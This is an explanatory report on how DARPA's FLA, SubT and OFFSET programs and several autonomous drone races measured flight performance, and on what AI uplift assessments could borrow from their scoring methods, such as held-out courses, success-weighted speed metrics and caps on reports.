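# How drone competitions and DARPA programs measured autonomous flight, and what an AI uplift assessment could borrow

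## What the drone programs and races were, and what an uplift assessment asks

Autonomous flight is flight in which onboard software senses, plans and steers with no human pilot. Since 2015 a handful of organizations have tested it on small multi-rotor drones under set rules, in warehouses, in woodland, underground and on indoor race tracks. The tests differ on nearly every point needed to interpret a score: whether every team flew the same drone, whether a person also flew the course, and whether the results were made public.

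An uplift assessment tests how much better people do a task with an AI model's help than without it. For drones, those people would be the builders, meaning the individuals or teams that produce the flight software. Contest organizers have spent a decade working out how to score flight, and anyone measuring what an AI model adds to a builder's work will need to score it too.

### Six programs and races

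DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran three of the six precedents. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) reviews the Fast Lightweight Autonomy program (FLA), in which three teams flew small drones at speed through cluttered places without a prior map or satellite positioning. In the Subterranean Challenge (SubT), teams sent many kinds of robots, including flying ones, to search underground spaces for artifacts, objects DARPA had hidden there. In OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), DARPA staged missions for swarms of small air and ground vehicles in city settings (DARPA, *OFFSET*).

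The other three were races through gates. In AlphaPilot (2019), run by the defense contractor Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League, teams raced identical drones. *First Ever Pro Drone Race Gave an A.I.-Piloted Aircraft the $1 Million* (Pressman, 2019) reported how the winner compared with a human pilot. In 2022 a University of Zurich group raced its drone Swift against champion pilots. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* describes the setting as a controlled lab. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held drone championships in April 2025 and January 2026, where autonomous drones raced first-person-view (FPV) pilots, who fly by video sent from the drone's camera.

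| | Years | Organizer | Task | What the organizers scored | Standard airframe? | Humans on the same course? | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLA | 2015–2018 | DARPA | Reach a goal through unknown, cluttered ground without GPS; later, also return | Success rate, average speed | Yes; teams added their own sensors, computers and software | Yes, a remote pilot | Phase 1 only, with team names removed |
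| SubT | 2018–2021 | DARPA | Search tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves | Points for artifacts | No; teams brought their own robots, or entered software in a virtual contest | No human entrants | Yes, leaderboards |
| OFFSET | 2017–2021 | DARPA | Swarm missions in city settings | No public score | No; various air and ground vehicles | No; people directed the swarm | No public scores |
| AlphaPilot | 2019 | Lockheed Martin, Drone Racing League | Fly a gate course | Race time | Yes | Yes, as a comparison for the winner | Yes |
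| Swift races | 2022 | University of Zurich | Race champion pilots through gates indoors | Race wins and times | Not applicable; one builder | Yes, head to head | Yes, in a journal paper |
| A2RL | 2025, 2026 | Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council; Drone Champions League in 2025 | Fly a gate course alone, among other drones, or against a person | Race times and knockout results | Yes in 2025; the organizers built it | Yes | Yes |

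A standard airframe is an identical drone that the organizers issue to every team, so that differences in score come mainly from software. The standard-airframe column matters for uplift because a general-purpose AI model would be most likely to help with software. *Aerial Field Robotics* (2024), a review of the field, groups SubT, FLA and AlphaPilot together as open competitions that sped up research on aerial autonomy. FLA does not fit that description well, because DARPA held no public events for it and only three teams took part.

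### The parts of autonomous flight

In its summary of FLA, DARPA divides autonomy into sensing, perception, planning and control. Sensing collects raw readings from cameras, an inertial measurement unit (a chip that measures acceleration and rotation) and sometimes a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Perception uses those readings to recognize what is around the drone, such as a wall, a doorway or a race gate, and to compute the drone's position, orientation and speed, which is called state estimation. Planning picks a path that reaches the goal and avoids the obstacles, and control turns the path into motor commands.

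Builders sometimes combine these parts. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Delft University of Technology entered at A2RL in 2025, in which one small neural network converts the estimated state directly into motor commands 500 times a second. In any design the parts form a loop. Each command moves the camera, so the next image depends on the last decision, and an error in the position estimate carries into every later plan.

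Under open sky, GPS makes autonomous flight much easier because it gives the drone's position to within a few metres, however long the flight lasts. The signal is unusable indoors and underground, thick tree cover weakens it, and an adversary can jam it. Flight in these conditions is called GPS-denied, and the drone must estimate its position from its own sensors.

Position estimates from those sensors drift. The software adds up accelerometer readings over time to get speed, then adds up speed to get distance. If the reading is off by a constant amount *b*, the position after *t* seconds is off by ½*bt*². An uncorrected error of 0.05 metres per second squared, about half a percent of gravity, puts the position off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Heading errors also cause larger misses the farther the drone flies. FLA's managers wanted flights of up to a kilometre,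 and at that range an error of one degree means a miss of about 17 metres, more than the roughly 12 metres that FLA's testers allowed around the goal.

A camera can limit drift because the apparent movement of fixed objects between frames gives a separate estimate of the drone's own movement. Bahnam and colleagues report that this works less well at racing speed because objects jump a long way between frames, the images blur, and the air acts on the drone in ways that are hard to model. Their accelerometers also regularly reached the top of their range in hard turns. Laboratories can avoid the problem with motion capture, which tracks the drone with outside cameras, but A2RL's organizers banned all external aids.

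Without GPS it is also hard to tell a drone where to go. Norton and Yanco compare the drone to a soldier looking for a landmark with a compass and a paper map that may be wrong. FLA's testers gave each team the goal's distance and compass bearing from the starting point, satellite imagery of the area, and pictures of the object at the goal. The drone had to recognize that object to know it had arrived.

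Mistakes in one part of a drone's software show up as failures in another. In *Project Pilot*, a series of indoor drone tests by the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI model wrote software to map an office from video, locate the drone on the map and steer it between rooms. The model did well on several of these parts when the testers scored each separately. When the drone flew in the office, errors in the map compounded in the later steps, and it flew at a wall that the software had misidentified as a doorway. Scoring only whole flights would have recorded a failure without showing how close the software had come to working.

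### Scoring the system and scoring the builder

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is a small example of an uplift experiment. The company randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. Both teams had to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, but only one could use Anthropic's AI model Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. The uplift is this difference in performance between the teams.

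The logic fits in one line of algebra. Let *Y*₁ be the score a builder would get with the AI model, and *Y*₀ the score the same builder would get without it. Then

uplift = average of *Y*₁ − average of *Y*₀

over all the builders of interest. Nobody can observe both scores for one builder on a fresh task, because a builder who has done the task once is no longer new to it. Random assignment gets round this. If chance alone decides who has the AI model, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, and the gap between their mean scores estimates the uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, who interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies, point out that the reasoning needs a stable treatment and a clear picture of what would have happened without it. AI models strain both conditions. A developer may update the model halfway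 through a study, and people in the group without AI may be used to working with it every day.

Project Fetch shows the second strain. Its participants all used Claude in their daily work, and Anthropic concedes that the half who lost it may have been more disoriented than people who had never had it, which would inflate the gap between the teams. The company also compared just two teams over a single day. RAND, a US research institute, ran a larger trial of the same form in computer security. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 participants took on a set of challenges, half with AI tools and half without. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A drone contest has far fewer builders. FLA had three teams, and Technology Innovation Institute's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous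 Drone Championship advances global expertise* gives 14 for the 2025 A2RL finals week.

Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that RAND used it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute used it for the help AI might give people with harmful aims, and OpenAI, which rarely used the term, used it for changes between versions of a model. This report uses RAND's broad sense, but the measured difference can also be zero or negative, so Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer.

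Contests have no such comparison built in. Judges at a race or a DARPA test score a finished system, meaning one drone running one version of its software on a given day. Suppose a team writes its drone's software with an AI model's help, and the drone completes 12 of 20 runs, a run being one scored attempt at a course. The success rate is 60 percent. Without the AI it could have been 55 percent, or 10 percent, and an assessor can't tell which from the 12 successes. To find out, the assessor needs results from builders of comparable skill who attempted the same task with the same drone but without the model. A winner's score is also a poor guide to what typical builders achieve, which is what an uplift assessment concerns, because teams choose to enter and the organizers of a time trial (a drone alone on the course against the clock) may count only the fastest attempt, as A2RL's did in 2025.

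The human baseline also means something different in an uplift assessment. In the races and in FLA, it is the score of human pilots on the same course, which shows how the software compares with a person at the controls. An uplift assessment instead compares against people who write software without AI, who need not know how to fly. Beating every champion pilot therefore doesn't by itself show that AI helped the drone's builder. Even a drone much slower than any pilot could be strong evidence of uplift if its builder was a beginner who could not have made it fly without AI.

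In a third, more recent arrangement, the AI model is the builder. In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the robot tasks with a newer Claude model working almost alone. The model took under 10 minutes to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without, though it too failed to bring the ball back. Andon Labs did much the same for drones in Project Pilot, comparing the models with software that its own staff had written with AI coding tools. Such results are relevant to uplift because a builder can hand over whatever the model can do alone. They do not measure uplift, because people may use a model badly or catch mistakes that it would have left in.

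### Military programs, sport and research

All three DARPA programs had military aims, and two were also meant for rescue work. DARPA wanted FLA's drones to scan buildings for threats before soldiers entered, look for a downed pilot under jungle canopy, and find survivors after an earthquake. *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (DARPA, 2018) also mentions the earthquake use. DARPA described SubT as a way to equip both warfighters and first responders. OFFSET was intended for combat, with infantry units directing upwards of 250 small vehicles.

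AlphaPilot was a sporting event sponsored by a weapons maker, and Swift was university research. A2RL belongs to a state research council and presents itself as a sport, but it held its 2026 championship during UMEX, an Abu Dhabi exhibition for unmanned systems, according to its organizers' press release, which ITWeb published as *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Commentators also see military meaning in the races. *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, 2026) describes the 2025 race in its subtitle as an overlooked "AlphaGo Moment" with implications for future war.

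So the task is a better guide than the sponsor to which tests an assessor could borrow. Reaching a goal, passing through gates and finding a backpack in a tunnel all test parts of autonomous flight without involving a weapon. An assessor can give such a task to ordinary volunteers and publish the rules, scores and failures. Publication matters because uplift studies often lack it. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons, and even published studies often omit key details of method because of safety concerns. Outsiders can check the records of FLA's Phase 1 tests and the A2RL races, but OFFSET left no public score to compare with.

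Uplift on a gate course would be evidence about flight software but little evidence about military use, because the drone knows the shape and size of every gate and nobody is trying to stop it. Kelly and colleagues warn of measures that capture only part of the ability in question, and a gate course is a clear case. Real flight tests are still worth the effort. In September 2026 Anthropic tested AI models on writing drone software in simulation only, and Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) calls that a clear limitation. FLA's testers, by contrast, could count several hundred attempts by real drones among real obstacles.

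## Success rates on harder and harder courses in DARPA's Fast Lightweight Autonomy tests

Those several hundred attempts were made in Phase 1 of FLA, which ran from 2015 to 2017. According to Norton and Yanco, DARPA wanted drones that could fly at up to 20 metres per second, complete ten-minute missions, and do all their computing on board with 20 watts of power. The three teams were from the University of Pennsylvania, a joint Draper laboratory and MIT group, and the company Scientific Systems. Over four experiments, their drones reached the goal in 250 of 812 runs. The success rate fell from 59 percent in the first experiment to 16 percent in the last.

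### How a run worked

DARPA settled on a standard airframe before it had chosen the teams. Its procurement notice, as reported by the trade site CBRNE Central, required identical platforms "to enable quantitative comparisons between different approaches to autonomy" and parts that a team could swap quickly after a crash. The airframe DARPA issued had a commercial frame, motors, propellers and an open-source autopilot. Teams chose their own sensors, and some fitted stereo cameras or a spinning lidar for certain experiments, so an FLA score reflects the choice of sensors as well as the quality of the code. An assessor who wanted to score software alone would have to standardize the sensors too.

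For each task, the testers wrote one mission file and gave it to every team. The file contained the goal's distance and bearing, a satellite image, pictures of the target object and a height limit, for example 4.3 metres. Without the limit, a drone could have flown over the trees and buildings and met no obstacles. Norton and Yanco present the mission files partly as a fairness measure, since a team with a better map would have scored higher for reasons unrelated to its software.

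The drone needed a reference for north to follow the compass bearing in its mission file. The testers put printed square markers, which a camera can read much like a QR code, on the takeoff platform and on an upright stand six metres away, lined up with magnetic north. The drone aligned itself to the markers, turned to the bearing and set off.

A red object, either a small utility vehicle or a barrel with hazard labels, stood at the goal. The testers defined a cylinder around it, about 12 metres in radius and 5 metres high, and pointed three synchronized cameras at it from different sides. A drone that appeared in all three pictures at the same moment was inside the cylinder. The check did not depend on GPS or on the drone's own position estimate. DARPA's *Smart Quadcopters Find their Way without Human Help or GPS* (2017) describes the last Phase 1 experiment, where an official observer shouted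 "Goal, Goal, Goal!" into a microphone once all three cameras had confirmed an arrival.

Twelve metres is generous compared with later simulated tests. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) counted a run as successful if the drone came within 5 metres of the goal. *FLYINGTRUST* (2025), a benchmark for navigation software, requires the drone to get within 2 metres in 90 seconds and stay there. The same zone is also harder to reach on longer courses, unless the drone spots the red object in time to correct its heading.

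As Norton and Yanco describe it, the camera check records only that the drone was in the cylinder, so a drone that flew through without recognizing the barrel would apparently pass. In simulation, *KinoUAV* (2026) separates recognizing the target from only flying past it, with one rate for flights that end within 6 metres of the target and another for flights that come within 20 metres of it at any point. The return leg in FLA partly made this distinction, because a drone that failed to recognize the barrel had no cue to turn round.

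### What the testers scored

The first metric was success in two stages: whether the drone reached the goal, and whether it then returned to the start. The second was average speed, which the testers calculated as

average speed = length of the shortest clear path ÷ flight time

The formula uses the length of the approximate shortest route around the obstacles, whatever route the drone took, so scores are lower than the drones' flying speeds. If the shortest route is 100 metres and a drone flies 150 metres at 10 metres per second, it takes 15 seconds and scores 6.7 metres per second. The testers calculated scores only for runs that reached the goal. If the drone also flew back, they calculated one score for both legs together.

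They also collected a human baseline on each task. A pilot flew the same type of drone by remote control, with 1.4 kilograms of added weight to match the load on the teams' drones. An assessor could use the pilot's score to judge whether a course was hard to fly at all or only hard for the software. However, Norton and Yanco cite no pilot scores when they discuss the four experiments, so the success rates they report come without that comparison.

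### The four experiments

The counts below are Norton and Yanco's, pooled over the three teams. The last column but one is simple division.

| | Course | Reached the goal | Returned to start | Returned, of those that reached the goal | Highest average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2016 | Mock warehouse inside a hangar | 71 of 120 (59%) | Not part of the task | – | 8.5 m/s |
| 2, November 2016 | Open ground, dense tree lines, a container or building | 39 of 136 (29%) | 19 of 136 (14%) | 49% | 5.5 m/s |
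| 3, January 2017 | More complex terrain, tree canopy, structures to fly through | 91 of 253 (36%) | 38 of 253 (15%) | 42% | None given |
| 4, May 2017 | Outdoors, into a building and back out | 49 of 303 (16%) | 23 of 303 (8%) | 47% | 7.5 m/s |

For Experiment 1, the testers built two aisles out of scaffolding towers, tarps and cardboard boxes. *Fast, Autonomous Flight in GPS-Denied and Cluttered Environments* (2017), which describes the Pennsylvania team's entry, reports a course about 65 metres long, with aisles 3 metres wide and gaps of at least 2.1 metres beside obstacles. The team's drone measured 0.76 metres across its rotors. The easiest task was a straight flight down an empty aisle. In the hardest, obstacles blocked the first aisle halfway along, and the drone had to find its way into the second. Some of the team's failures came from drift, because the smooth floor gave the cameras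 little to track.

The testers moved the obstacles and changed the starting position between runs of the same task. If the course had stayed the same, a builder could have programmed a fixed route (forward 20 metres, left 3, forward again) and the drone would have finished without detecting a single box. Even without a fixed route, a team that flies one layout repeatedly will adjust its software until it works there, and the score will then be a poor guide to how the drone performs elsewhere. Varying the layouts guards against this overfitting because a solution to one arrangement fails on the next. The teams knew beforehand only the possible obstacles, the minimum and maximum width of the aisle openings, and a short description such as two aisles with one forced change between them. Each layout was thus a held-out course, one that the builders had not seen before the scored runs. A team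 had to succeed three times on different layouts before a task counted as complete.

Experiment 2 moved outdoors and added the return leg. The testers stopped varying the layouts because they reasoned that changing light and wind already made every run different. That is only partly convincing, because the trees stay in place even as light and wind change what the cameras record and how the drone handles. A team that has encountered a particular tree line once can prepare for it, so a fixed outdoor course was no longer a held-out test after the first attempt. DARPA's account of the last experiment describes teams doing this kind of preparation, adjusting their software on laptops between runs and launching again.

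In Experiment 3 the drones had to fly under tree canopy and through structures such as a hangar tent, where the light changed abruptly. The teams made almost twice as many runs as before, and their success rate rose from 29 to 36 percent, though the increase could partly be chance. Experiment 4, in central Florida, combined the earlier challenges. In its final task, the drones had to fly through dense scrub, across an open aircraft apron, through a large door into a dim hangar, around the obstacles inside to the barrel, and back to the start.

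DARPA's account of those four days describes how runs failed. Some drones stopped, hovered and flew back to the start, as their builders had programmed them to do when the software had no next step. One came close to the target in a forest clearing, then turned into the wrong clearing and kept going. A safety pilot took over by emergency radio link when a drone left the permitted area or headed for an object at speed, but a few times the pilot was too late. DARPA also reports that in every morning and afternoon session at least one team completed the mission and returned to or near the start. That is compatible with 23 returns in 303 runs, but a reader of the press account alone would be unlikely to guess that so few runs ended in a return.

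### Why the falling rates do not show falling capability

The testers made the courses harder from one experiment to the next and never reused one unchanged, so changes in the success rates reflect both the teams' progress and the added difficulty. Difficulty alone can change a success rate substantially. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, the same software flew through simulated forests at 10 metres per second and succeeded in 90 percent of runs on the easy setting and 60 percent on the hard one, which differed only in the density of obstacles.

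Distance has a similar effect. *AvoidBench* (2023), a test suite for obstacle avoidance, treats success as falling exponentially with the length of the flight. The reasoning is that if a drone runs the same small risk of failure on every metre, its chance of getting through *d* metres is

*S*(*d*) = e^(−λ*d*)

where λ is the risk per metre. A rate of 59 percent over the 65-metre warehouse course gives a λ of about 0.008. With exactly the same software, the rate over 200 metres would be 20 percent. Real courses don't have a constant risk per metre, and open ground is easier than an aisle full of boxes, so this is no estimate for the outdoor experiments. But a fall from 59 to 29 percent needs no loss of skill to explain it.

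Scoring the outbound and return legs separately helps show where the drones had difficulty. In all three outdoor experiments, between 42 and 49 percent of the drones that reached the goal also got home. Between Experiments 3 and 4 that share rose slightly while the share reaching the goal fell by more than half, so the extra difficulty of Experiment 4 was on the outbound leg. A single pass or fail for the whole mission would have shown only a drop from 15 to 8 percent. These figures don't establish that the return leg was easier, because the drones that reached the goal came disproportionately from the teams and tasks with the best chances.

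Pooled success rates also depend on how often each task was flown. Suppose a team succeeds 90 percent of the time on an easy task and 30 percent on a hard one, and flies each until it has three successes. It will need about 3 runs for the easy task and 10 for the hard one, so its pooled rate will be about 45 percent, although the average of the two rates is 60. Something like this may have happened in the warehouse, where the rules called for three successes. In the last experiment, each team had several spare drones and a 20-minute slot per task, and tried to fit in as many attempts as it could. A crash in the first trees takes less time than a full round trip, so more failures than successes could fit into a slot.

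DARPA observed that some teams did better indoors around obstacles and others among trees or over open ground. A pooled success rate hides this difference. Norton and Yanco chart results for each task but don't name the teams. If the testers had flown one 2016 course again at every later experiment, its success rate would have shown directly whether the software was improving.

### Speed counted only on successful runs

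A drone that crashes has no finishing time, and FLA's speed metric leaves it out of the average. This can bias the results, because speed affects whether a drone crashes and therefore whether its run counts. If a cautious team flies at 5 metres per second and completes 18 of 20 runs, while a reckless team flies at 10 metres per second and completes 2 of 20, the reckless team scores twice as high.

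Flying faster makes success harder because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The Pennsylvania team's software always planned a path that ended in a full stop at the edge of the area the drone had mapped, because an undiscovered obstacle could be just beyond it. A drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 5 metres to stop from 7 metres per second and 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, which is more than half the length of the warehouse course.

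*Robust and Efficient Depth-based Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Miniaturized UAVs* (2022) reports real flights that show the bias, in indoor tests of a miniature drone with four speed limits. The drone covered the most distance with a limit of 1.5 metres per second when only successful flights were counted, but with a limit of 1 metre per second when all flights were counted. At 2 metres per second, only 2 of 20 flights succeeded, so an average over successes rests on those two.

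The bias can also go the other way. If a single team flies some runs slowly and some fast, and mostly the fast ones crash, the average speed over successful runs will be lower than the average speed the team attempted. An assessor cannot tell from the average over successes alone which way it is biased.

One fix is to count every failed run as zero and average over all attempts. The cautious team then scores 4.5 metres per second and the reckless one 1. *KinoUAV* applies the same idea to distance with a measure called success weighted by path length, which scores each successful flight by how direct its route was, gives failed flights zero, and averages over all flights. For FLA, the counts give at least an upper limit on average speed. In Experiment 4, 49 of 303 runs reached the goal and none of those averaged more than 7.5 metres per second, so the average over all runs, with failures at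 zero, was at most 1.2. The same calculation gives at most 5.0 for the warehouse and 1.6 for Experiment 2. These figures are harsh, since a drone that stopped just outside the goal zone scores the same zero as one that crashed on takeoff. They also combine speed and reliability, which a user may value differently. Reporting the success rate next to the speed avoids most of the misreading, as does stating how many runs the speed comes from.

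Researchers still report speed the way FLA did. *AirDreamer* (2026) compares navigation methods by success rate and by the average speed of successful runs, over 150 simulated runs for each method. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023), on drone tests partly held at the University of Massachusetts Lowell centre where Norton and Yanco work, includes a navigation chart of average speeds that leaves out every test below 100 percent completion. *AsterNav* (2026), on a system for flying in the dark, instead leaves runs out of its success rate. Its overall result of 43 successes in 45 runs excludes five forest flights at higher speed. The paper openly states this and gives a fair reason, that five flights were too few to be statistically useful, but the result describes only the slower flights.

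### The 20 metres per second headline

Norton and Yanco say the most notable result of Experiment 3 was autonomous flight at 20 metres per second, the program's target speed. In the same experiment, 38 of 253 runs (15 percent) reached the goal and came back. The speed result doesn't show how often drones completed the course, and Norton and Yanco don't say over what distance or terrain a drone held that speed. In the other three experiments, the best average speed over a course was between 5.5 and 8.5 metres per second.

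Reports from two of the teams suggest that the drones reached their top speeds in open areas. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Draper, MIT Researchers Equip UAV with Vision for GNSS-Denied Navigation* reports speeds of up to 10 metres per second in cluttered areas and 20 in open ones for the Draper and MIT drone. Mohta, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Experiments in Fast, Autonomous, GPS-Denied Quadrotor Flight*, report about 18 metres per second for the Pennsylvania drone, which flew preset straight lines of 300 metres over an empty field to test its state estimation and control. At higher speeds it lost height because its motors were already at maximum thrust. This result is evidence about the airframe and the position estimate, but not about obstacle avoidance, because the drone had nothing to avoid.

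An earlier announcement had already caused confusion by running two separate achievements together. In January 2016, before the first experiment, the teams collected flight data in a hangar on Cape Cod. DARPA's *FLA Program Takes Flight* (2016) begins by reporting that quadcopters "did manage to edge their way around obstacles and achieve their target speeds". Further down, it reports that the flights had confirmed the airframe could reach 20 metres per second with its sensors on board, and that drones had flown around obstacles without a pilot "at slow speed". There were also several crashes.

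Many readers saw only coverage that merged the drone's top speed with its autonomous flight. Engadget's *Watch DARPA's tiny drone do 45 MPH indoors, autonomously* (2016) and New Atlas' *DARPA's fully-loaded quadcopter autonomously navigates an indoor maze at 45 mph* both credited the software with flying at full speed among the obstacles. Defense One's *The Military's Super-Fast Bird Drone* (2016) distinguished the top speed from the autonomous manoeuvring, which it called "not that fast". Commenters on the hobby forum DIY Drones pointed out that DARPA's own video labelled the fast run "tele-operated", meaning that a person was steering. One of them guessed from the video that the autonomous part ran at about 1 metre per second, which fits DARPA's "slow speed". In the host base's own report, *Otis ANG Base hosts autonomous UAV testing*, Sandland wrote that such speeds were possible in a straight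 line but far harder among walls, doors and windows.

### Why Phase 2 gave no comparison

Phase 2 ended with flights in a mock town in Georgia in June 2018, and Norton and Yanco leave it out of their review. All three teams had flown the same tasks in Phase 1, but for Phase 2 DARPA told each team to concentrate on its own strengths, so their tasks differed. According to DARPA, the MIT and Draper team flew outdoors between buildings and identified parked cars, relying on a single camera as far as possible. The Pennsylvania team's drone entered a building through a second-storey window with inches to spare, searched along a hallway, flew down a stairwell and left through an open door.

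The two teams' drones had also diverged. Pennsylvania's new one was about half the size of its predecessor and less than half the weight, so that it could fit through the window. Because the teams flew different drones on different tasks, one team's success rate would have been no guide to the other's. DARPA's account describes successful flights but doesn't give the number of attempts for either team.

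## Points for finding and locating objects in the Subterranean Challenge

FLA's success rates counted a near miss as a failure, while the Subterranean Challenge (SubT) gave partial credit. A team earned a point for each artifact that its robots found and located, so a team that located 7 of 20 scored 7. Partial credit would help an uplift assessment because many beginners would never complete a full mission, and a pass-or-fail test would give nearly all of them zero. But DARPA awarded SubT's points to whole teams of walking, driving and flying robots, and one of the two top-scoring teams in the 2021 final got no points from its drones.

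### How a team earned a point

DARPA modelled the task on a rescue, in which a small group wants to know what is inside a collapsed mine or a cave before entering. Each team's robots set off from a staging area at the entrance, searched the course and sent back what they found. The team then reported each object, called an artifact, to DARPA's command post, a computer that checked the report within about a second. Under DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021), a report earned one point if it gave the right type of artifact and a position within 5 metres of the true one. The prize round had ten types: survivors (heated mannequins), cell phones, backpacks, fire extinguishers, drills, vents, gas, ropes, helmets and cubes. Teams knew the types and the total number of artifacts, but not their locations or the number of each type.

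All positions were relative to the starting gate. DARPA put surveyed markers on the gate and 15 to 30 metres inside it so that robots could align their maps. The 5-metre limit tested state estimation as well as object recognition, because a heading error of one degree shifts a position by 5 metres at a distance of 286 metres.

Suppose a backpack lies 100 metres in from the gate and 20 metres to the left. A team reports it at 102 metres in and 21 metres to the left. The error is √(2² + 1²), or 2.2 metres, so the report earns a point. Next the team reports a fire extinguisher 4 metres too far in and 4 metres too far to the left. The error is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 metres, so the report earns nothing. Then the software mistakes a piece of cable for a rope, and the team's report of a rope also earns nothing. The team now has 1 point from three reports. If a robot later locates the extinguisher more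 accurately, the team can report it again and score, but this will use a fourth report.

In the final, each team had two 30-minute preliminary runs and one 60-minute prize run, and only the prize run determined the winner. One human supervisor could see data from the robots and send them commands. Up to four teammates could launch the robots, change batteries and make repairs, but DARPA did not let them see maps or artifact data. The supervisor could steer a robot by remote control, though DARPA expected weak radio links to make that impractical.

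Teams earned no points directly for speed. DARPA broke ties in favor of the team that had reported its last artifact earlier. If teams were still tied, it compared the times of their first successful reports, then the times their first robots entered the course.

### What the cap on reports does to guessing

DARPA accepted at most 45 reports in the prize run, which had 40 artifacts, and 25 reports in runs with 20 artifacts. Reporting the same artifact twice counted as two reports. *NeBula* (2021), by Team CoSTAR, a group from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and several universities, describes this limit as a "reporting budget" that teams must use carefully.

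Without a cap on reports, a team could score by covering the map with guesses. In a kilometre of narrow passage, reports every 10 metres would put every artifact within about 5 metres of some report. Naming all ten artifact types at each of the 100 positions would take 1,000 reports and collect nearly all 40 points without a robot recognizing anything. A team limited to 45 of those reports, picked at random, would expect 40 × 0.045, or 1.8 points. DARPA also reserved the right to reject reports from places that none of the team's robots had explored.

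The cap does much less to discourage a few false alarms. A team that sends *w* wrong reports can score at most 45 − *w*. A team that could find all 40 artifacts would lose a point for every wrong report after the fifth. A team that could find only 23 could send 22 wrong reports without losing points, so near the end of the hour it has good reason to use its remaining reports on doubtful sightings. An assessor who cared about false alarms would have to measure them separately, for instance by the share of reports that scored.

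*Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes the entry of CSIRO Data61, the Australian team that tied for the top score. During the prize run, the robots sent their supervisor 203 sightings, of which 29 were real artifacts and 174 were false alarms. If the supervisor had passed on 45 of them at random, about 6 would have been real. The supervisor instead went through the pictures and scored 23 points, so the score reflects one person's judgement under time pressure as well as the quality of the detection software. In the first preliminary run, about a quarter of the 175 false alarms were parts of the robot itself, picked up by its cameras.

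### Undisclosed courses in three kinds of terrain

Timothy Chung, who managed the program for DARPA, described its design in a 2022 paper with Orekhov. According to Kottege and colleagues' summary of that paper, DARPA drew up the challenge with extensive input from first responders and wanted it to set new benchmarks for the field. DARPA held the Tunnel Circuit in a research coal mine in 2019 and the Urban Circuit in an unfinished nuclear power plant in 2020. It cancelled the physical Cave Circuit because of the pandemic. The final, in a cavern under Louisville, Kentucky, combined tunnel, urban and cave terrain. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes a single sloping entrance tunnel that led to three openings, one for each kind of terrain, with further connections between the sections. DARPA said it mixed the terrain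 to reward versatile systems over ones tailored to a single setting.

The course was also dark, with smoke, mud, stairs, passages about a metre wide and some barriers that moved during a run. Popular Science's *These robots are DARPA's hope for the future of cave warfare* describes a legged robot from the winning team that spent several minutes walking into a hanging false wall, backing up and walking into it again. Smoke and darkness tested whether the software could navigate when the sensors returned poor data.

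Poor communications affected the score more directly, because a sighting earned a point only if the report reached the command post before time ran out. Rock blocks radio, so teams had their robots drop relay units along the way or drive back into range. CSIRO's robots detected one artifact in the prize run but could not get the data out in time. An artifact could therefore score zero because no robot went near it, because a robot passed without recognizing it, or because the report was late or misplaced. Kottege and colleagues break down their own result this way. CSIRO's robots never passed 9 of the 40 artifacts, passed 3 without detecting them, and detected the other 28, but the team did not score all of those. FLA's separate scores for the outbound and return legs gave similar information, but CSIRO's breakdown shows more about which part of the system failed.

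DARPA went further than FLA's testers to keep the course secret. It barred teams from the site except during their own runs and announced that it would add sections, block passages and move artifacts between runs. For the prize round, it isolated the supervisor and crew of every team still waiting to compete, took away their phones and monitored the radio spectrum for cheating. Without such measures, when several teams attempt the same course in turn, later teams could learn from earlier ones.

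The prize course was not fully held-out, because DARPA did not expressly forbid teams to use what they had learned in their own earlier runs, and CSIRO used what it had learned. In both preliminary runs, its leading legged robot fell on the same set of train tracks in the urban section. In the prize run, the supervisor lowered the priority of the area leading to those tracks, and the robot got past that part of the course. Every team had two preliminary runs, so the comparison between teams stayed fair. But a score of 23 out of 40 on a partly familiar course probably overstates what the same robots would have found in a new one.

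### What a tie at 23 can rank

Eight teams competed in the physical final in September 2021. CERBERUS, a group that included ETH Zurich and the University of Nevada, Reno, found 23 of the 40 artifacts, and so did CSIRO Data61. MARBLE, a team from the University of Colorado and its partners, came third with 18, according to Robohub's *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*. Tranzatto and colleagues report that CERBERUS sent its last successful report with more than a minute left and CSIRO with less than 30 seconds left. CERBERUS therefore won the tie-break and received $2 million, while CSIRO received $1 million.

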